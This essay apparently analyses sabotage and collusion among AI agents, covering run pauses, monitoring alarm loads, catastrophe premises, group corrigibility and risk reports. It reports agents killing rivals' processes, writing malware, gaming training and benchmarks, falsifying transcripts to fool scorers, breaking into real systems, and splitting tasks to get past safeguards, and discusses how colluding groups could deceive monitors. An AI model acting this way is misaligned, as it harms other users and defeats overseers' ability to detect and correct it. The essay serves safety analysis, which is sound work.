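OpenAI's new rules also cover who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. This is harder to settle when agents serve different users, since each user may have authority over only one of them. Stopping that one agent can make things worse, because the rival agent then gets the disputed resource. A company should therefore name a person on duty who is allowed to pause the whole group, including other teams' agents.

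The pause also has to stop background programs the agents started, because a script that kills a rival's process can keep running after the agent that wrote it has stopped. A service that customers depend on should stay up during the pause, with changes to it frozen. Agents with no part in the conflict lose working time, so pausing every agent makes sense only when people can't yet tell which ones are involved, or when the damage is spreading.

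### Restoring damaged work

Someone should save a copy of the system before anyone repairs it. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, it also cleared the agents' message board, from which staff might have learned what they were dealing with.

Repair starts from the last version known to be sound, so the company needs backups that the agents can't change. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. It threw away three days of training, resumed from an earlier saved version of the model and changed the training tasks. A rollback like this discards good work along with bad. With joined records, a company can often instead restore only the damaged files, correct false reports and redo whatever other agents built on them.

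Finally, somebody has to remove the cause before the agents start again, which OpenAI's repair in July failed to do.

### How many alarms people can handle

Suppose 1,000 agents each run 500 commands a day, and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless command in a thousand. That produces about 500 false alarms a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 83 hours, or the full working day of about ten people. If the monitor also flags five real cases, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time.

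Group-level records can help a company decide which alarms to check first. An alarm deserves priority if another agent's work failed on the same resource at about the same time. But if the company checked only those alarms, it would miss damage that hasn't shown up yet.

Anthropic ran into this limit in spring 2026 with its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. Automated checks flagged faulty environments for people to review, but faults began to appear faster than the company could deal with them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Even so, reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

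## Whether sabotage between agents could lead to catastrophe

The known cases of sabotage between agents damaged test systems and other agents' work. A catastrophe would be harm on a far larger scale, such as many deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. The argument that sabotage could lead to one needs four premises:

1. Agents will run systems whose failure is very costly.
2. Some of these agents will have conflicting aims.
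3. People won't notice the conflict, or won't correct it, in time.
4. The damage will spread before anyone contains it.

All four conditions have to hold for the same system at the same time, so together they are less likely than any one alone. The harm might be direct, for instance if agents fought over software that balances a power grid. It might also be indirect: if one agent at an AI company corrupts the safety tests that another agent runs, the company could release a dangerous model that it believes is safe.

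### Agents in charge of costly systems

AI companies already use agents for sensitive work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned agents, roughly those that act against their developers' intentions, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz's list of them includes undermining safety research, hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models and undermining decisions within major governments. An agent could do several of these things by sabotaging another agent, since agents now do part of the research and write much of the code.

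It is less certain that sabotage between agents could cause a catastrophe directly. Operators of dangerous equipment usually keep manual controls and backups, and the sabotage would have to disable those too. This protection is weaker if operators also put agents in charge of the backups.

### Conflicting aims

Agents have already come into conflict because of contradictory orders, launch errors and scarce resources, so with enough agents some conflict is almost certain. But agents with conflicting aims don't always commit sabotage. Opus 5 agents never took over other users' jobs in the token-budget experiment, and the newer Claude models ended most of their migration fights in truces.

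Agents that work for rival companies or states may not reach such truces. The migration agents were copies of one model, and a person could have ended their conflict by choosing one language. Rival states' agents might have conflicting aims because the states do. Nobody would have authority over both sides, and an agent that agreed to a truce might be acting against its own government's wishes.

### Noticing and correcting the conflict

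Companies sometimes notice their agents' misconduct very late. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins, but the review missed a set of transcripts, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

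The larger scan makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked more break-ins of this kind. It provides little evidence about sabotage between agents, because it looked for signs of internet access, and an agent can kill another agent's process without going online.

A break-in at another company can also stay hidden longer than a fight over a vital service. When the service failed, people would know something was wrong, even if they blamed a bug at first. Subtle damage, such as altered results in a safety experiment, could more easily go unnoticed for months.

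Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that the company's monitoring would catch at least one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one in 50 is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). With a 1% chance per attempt, it is 39%. The attempts might also not be independent, since copies of one model could all use the same gap in the monitoring. Mowshowitz doubts the argument because staff could detect an attempt without recognising it as serious, if the warning signs looked like the milder misbehaviour they already see and tolerate.

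### Spread, the weakest premise

The claim that the damage will spread before anyone contains it has the least evidence. In the known cases, the sabotage stayed within the machines or directories where the agents worked. Sabotage between agents often doesn't spread, because an agent that has locked out its rivals can finish its task and has no reason to attack other systems. The migration agents did write self-replicating malware, but Anthropic doesn't report that any of it left the test machines.

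For sabotage to become a catastrophe, the harm would have to spread beyond the system first damaged. Many other systems might depend on that one, or a harmful instruction might pass from agent to agent. Such instructions did spread in experiments, but a short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all of them. Behaviour can also spread quickly among agents, as when a message board at OpenAI grew to about 1,200 agents within days, though those agents were mainly cooperating.

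This premise could become more plausible as companies connect more agents. A single event might also set off many agents at once, without anything passing between them.

### Many agents failing together

Anderson considers this kind of correlated failure more dangerous than AI companies assume. Many older accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe describe an agent that secretly pursues the same bad goal wherever it works. Anderson thinks the OpenAI incident shows that agents can also be dangerous when they misbehave only in certain situations. Because copies of a model tend to misbehave in the same situations, a large group of them could suddenly start misbehaving together.

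He describes two ways this might happen. Ideas or behaviours can spread between agents, as in the experiments with harmful instructions. Or many agents may encounter the same harmful material in a shared environment, such as the repository that holds most of an AI company's code. In the second case, the failures could start at almost the same time, and isolating the first agent to misbehave would not protect the others.

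This matters for safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a model is safe enough to use. A developer might argue that its model has no consistent hidden goal and is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If Anderson is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because thousands of copies of a model without such a goal could still misbehave at once.

The OpenAI incident is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Anderson acknowledges that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. He also considers correlated failures less risky than agents deliberately plotting together. Copies that fail in the same way might all stop working, or all break the same rule, without sabotaging each other.

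### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

A group of agents can also lack a safety property that each of its members has. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, cited by Anderson, show that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a definition that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015, under which a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break.

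A group of agents can be hard to shut down even if each one complies when told to stop. In a hypothetical case, two agents maintain a factory's software. Each shuts down immediately when a person tells it to, but each also has the task of restarting any program that stops. When an engineer shuts down either agent, the other restarts it, so the pair keeps running unless both stop at nearly the same moment.

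Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also sets out a narrower requirement, that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. The factory agents meet this requirement too, because they never prevent a request and only undo its effect afterwards.

The problem in this example is that the second agent can't tell whether the first crashed or a person stopped it. A shared list of shutdown orders that agents must check before restarting anything would solve this. The list would not help if the agents had instructions from people who disagreed, since each agent could accept correction from its own user while the group as a whole followed nobody.

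The migration fights came close to this, though the agents had no plan to resist people. A watchdog that restarts a program whenever a rival kills it will also restart the program when an engineer kills it. Agents that protect themselves from each other can therefore become harder for people to stop, even if they would obey a direct order.

Agents may also fail to ask for correction. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) analyses an agent that faces an adversary, doesn't know exactly which game it is playing and can ask a person what to do. The agent is typically more likely to ask when it is more uncertain. The migration agents quickly became confident that their rivals were hostile, which may be one reason many kept fighting instead of asking.

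Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that tests of individual agents can't guarantee a safe group. Their result only covers what can happen, so a company can't use it to estimate how often real groups become incorrigible or how much damage they would do.

Other evidence from Anderson concerns harmful abilities. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents carried out. Each of these agents might have refused the whole job, but together they completed tasks that their safeguards should have blocked. People directed this campaign, so it is evidence about misuse, not about agents sabotaging each other. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than a single agent using the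 same model.

### Reasons for less concern

So far, agents have mostly sabotaged each other in pursuit of small goals, such as finishing a migration or solving a maths problem. An agent with a goal like this has little reason to continue the sabotage once its task is done. Anthropic deliberately set up the migration conflict, and most fights between newer models in that experiment ended in truces.

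Anthropic found that Claude's aims were similarly narrow in the four break-ins. Claude was working on cybersecurity exercises and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic, the models never tried to do anything beyond solving the exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Each incident involved a single Claude agent that didn't try to coordinate with others. Anthropic's assessment doesn't cover the UK AI Security Institute's test, where, according to Anderson, Mythos 5 agents used accounts that other agents had created.

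A narrow goal limits how long an agent causes trouble, but not how much damage it does in that time. An agent with the same goal of completing a migration could shut down a test server or a hospital's records system. Anthropic identifies two alignment problems behind that summer's incidents, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked.

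### Anthropic's risk rating and METR's review

In an earlier assessment, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low", though higher than for previous models. It raised the rating to "low" in the August 2026 report. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks its detailed claims support a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

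The rating covers models that Anthropic had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It doesn't estimate how likely agents are to sabotage each other. None of the report's eight pathways concerns conflict between agents, so such conflict would count only if it led to one of the listed outcomes, such as corrupted safety research.

Mowshowitz also objects that the report focuses on intentional harm. In his view, most of the harm in the OpenAI incident was a side effect of the agents pursuing something else. Much sabotage between agents is similar, since the saboteur foresees the harm but is mainly trying to finish its own task. A low risk of intentional harm is therefore only partly reassuring.

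Anthropic lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. Models might be better at hiding their actions than the company believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, or misbehaviour that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anderson finds the report broadly reasonable about present risk but thinks it underestimates the chance that many agents will fail together in critical work.

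METR published its review of the misalignment assessment in October. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

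If limited capability is the main protection, it will weaken as models improve, and more will depend on safeguards and alignment, in which METR had less confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) suggests that this may happen soon. With much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR again judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

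### Whether rivalry helps people see what agents do

Rivalry between agents might help human oversight, because an agent that is harmed by another's misconduct has a reason to report it and may understand the other's work better than a person does. Agents that cheat together don't have that reason, and none of the OpenAI agents alerted anyone to the attack on Hugging Face.

The migration experiment supports this idea less than it first appears to. Agents asked for a person to step in, but Anthropic describes these requests as part of the truces, when the agents had recognised that their instructions conflicted and stopped fighting. The requests are therefore better evidence that cooperation helps oversight. While still rivals, the agents hid their scripts and disguised malicious code as each other's.

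Fighting also destroys evidence. An agent that loses access to a server loses the logs that could prove its complaint. A rival may make a false accusation to get its opponent shut down, and after a long fight a person may have no reliable way to check the accusation. Even a truce can remove evidence, because the agents often cleaned up their malicious code. This repairs the service but removes code that an investigator would want to examine.

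The known fights show that rivalry between agents can reveal a problem, mainly through visible damage, but they give little reason to trust a rival's account of who caused it. A company could make rivalry more useful by giving each agent a way to reach a person and keeping the logs where no agent can change them. People could then check accusations against those logs. The experiments so far don't measure how often a rival's accusations would be true.

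### Agents that fight and agents that collude

Collusion between agents probably poses a greater risk of catastrophe than sabotage does. Agents that sabotage each other spend much of their effort undoing each other's work, and the results are often visible, whereas colluding agents can combine their abilities and have a shared interest in staying hidden. People are therefore more likely to notice collusion too late, and the damage is more likely to spread. In the OpenAI incident, agents used break-in methods that others had posted, and Anderson thinks they might otherwise have failed. One agent justified continuing the attack by noting that its peers were already doing it.

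Anderson also argues that colluding groups will tend to pursue more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent with a large goal needs more computing power and access than it has, so it has more reason to recruit others. If an agent in the group adopts a more ambitious goal, it will also try harder to persuade the others to pursue it. When companies shut down the groups they find, the surviving groups will tend to be more secretive and persistent, traits that Anderson expects to go with greater ambition.

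The evidence for this is mixed, as he acknowledges. OpenAI's agents mostly looked for others after they got stuck, which fits his account of how groups form. But the group kept to its modest goal of getting the answers to a test. An ambitious goal may also be harder to spread, because agents can more easily justify cheating on a test than seizing control of a company.

Conflict could still be the greater danger in systems that can't tolerate a short interruption. A brief fight between agents over a power grid could do harm before anyone worked out its cause, whereas agents that colluded to cheat on a test might not affect the grid. Competition can also do damage without any sabotage. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, describes how better price comparison by AI could force companies to treat their workers worse to survive. Its examples are not necessarily large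 enough to threaten humanity.

The two dangers can also combine if a colluding group disables or deceives the agent that monitors it, then continues its work unobserved. This is a more plausible route to catastrophe than a fight between agents over a programming language, because people would lose the monitor they relied on to notice the problem. Some of the OpenAI agents tested ways to falsify transcripts to deceive a benchmark's scoring program, and a group with a more ambitious goal would have the same reason to deceive a safety monitor.
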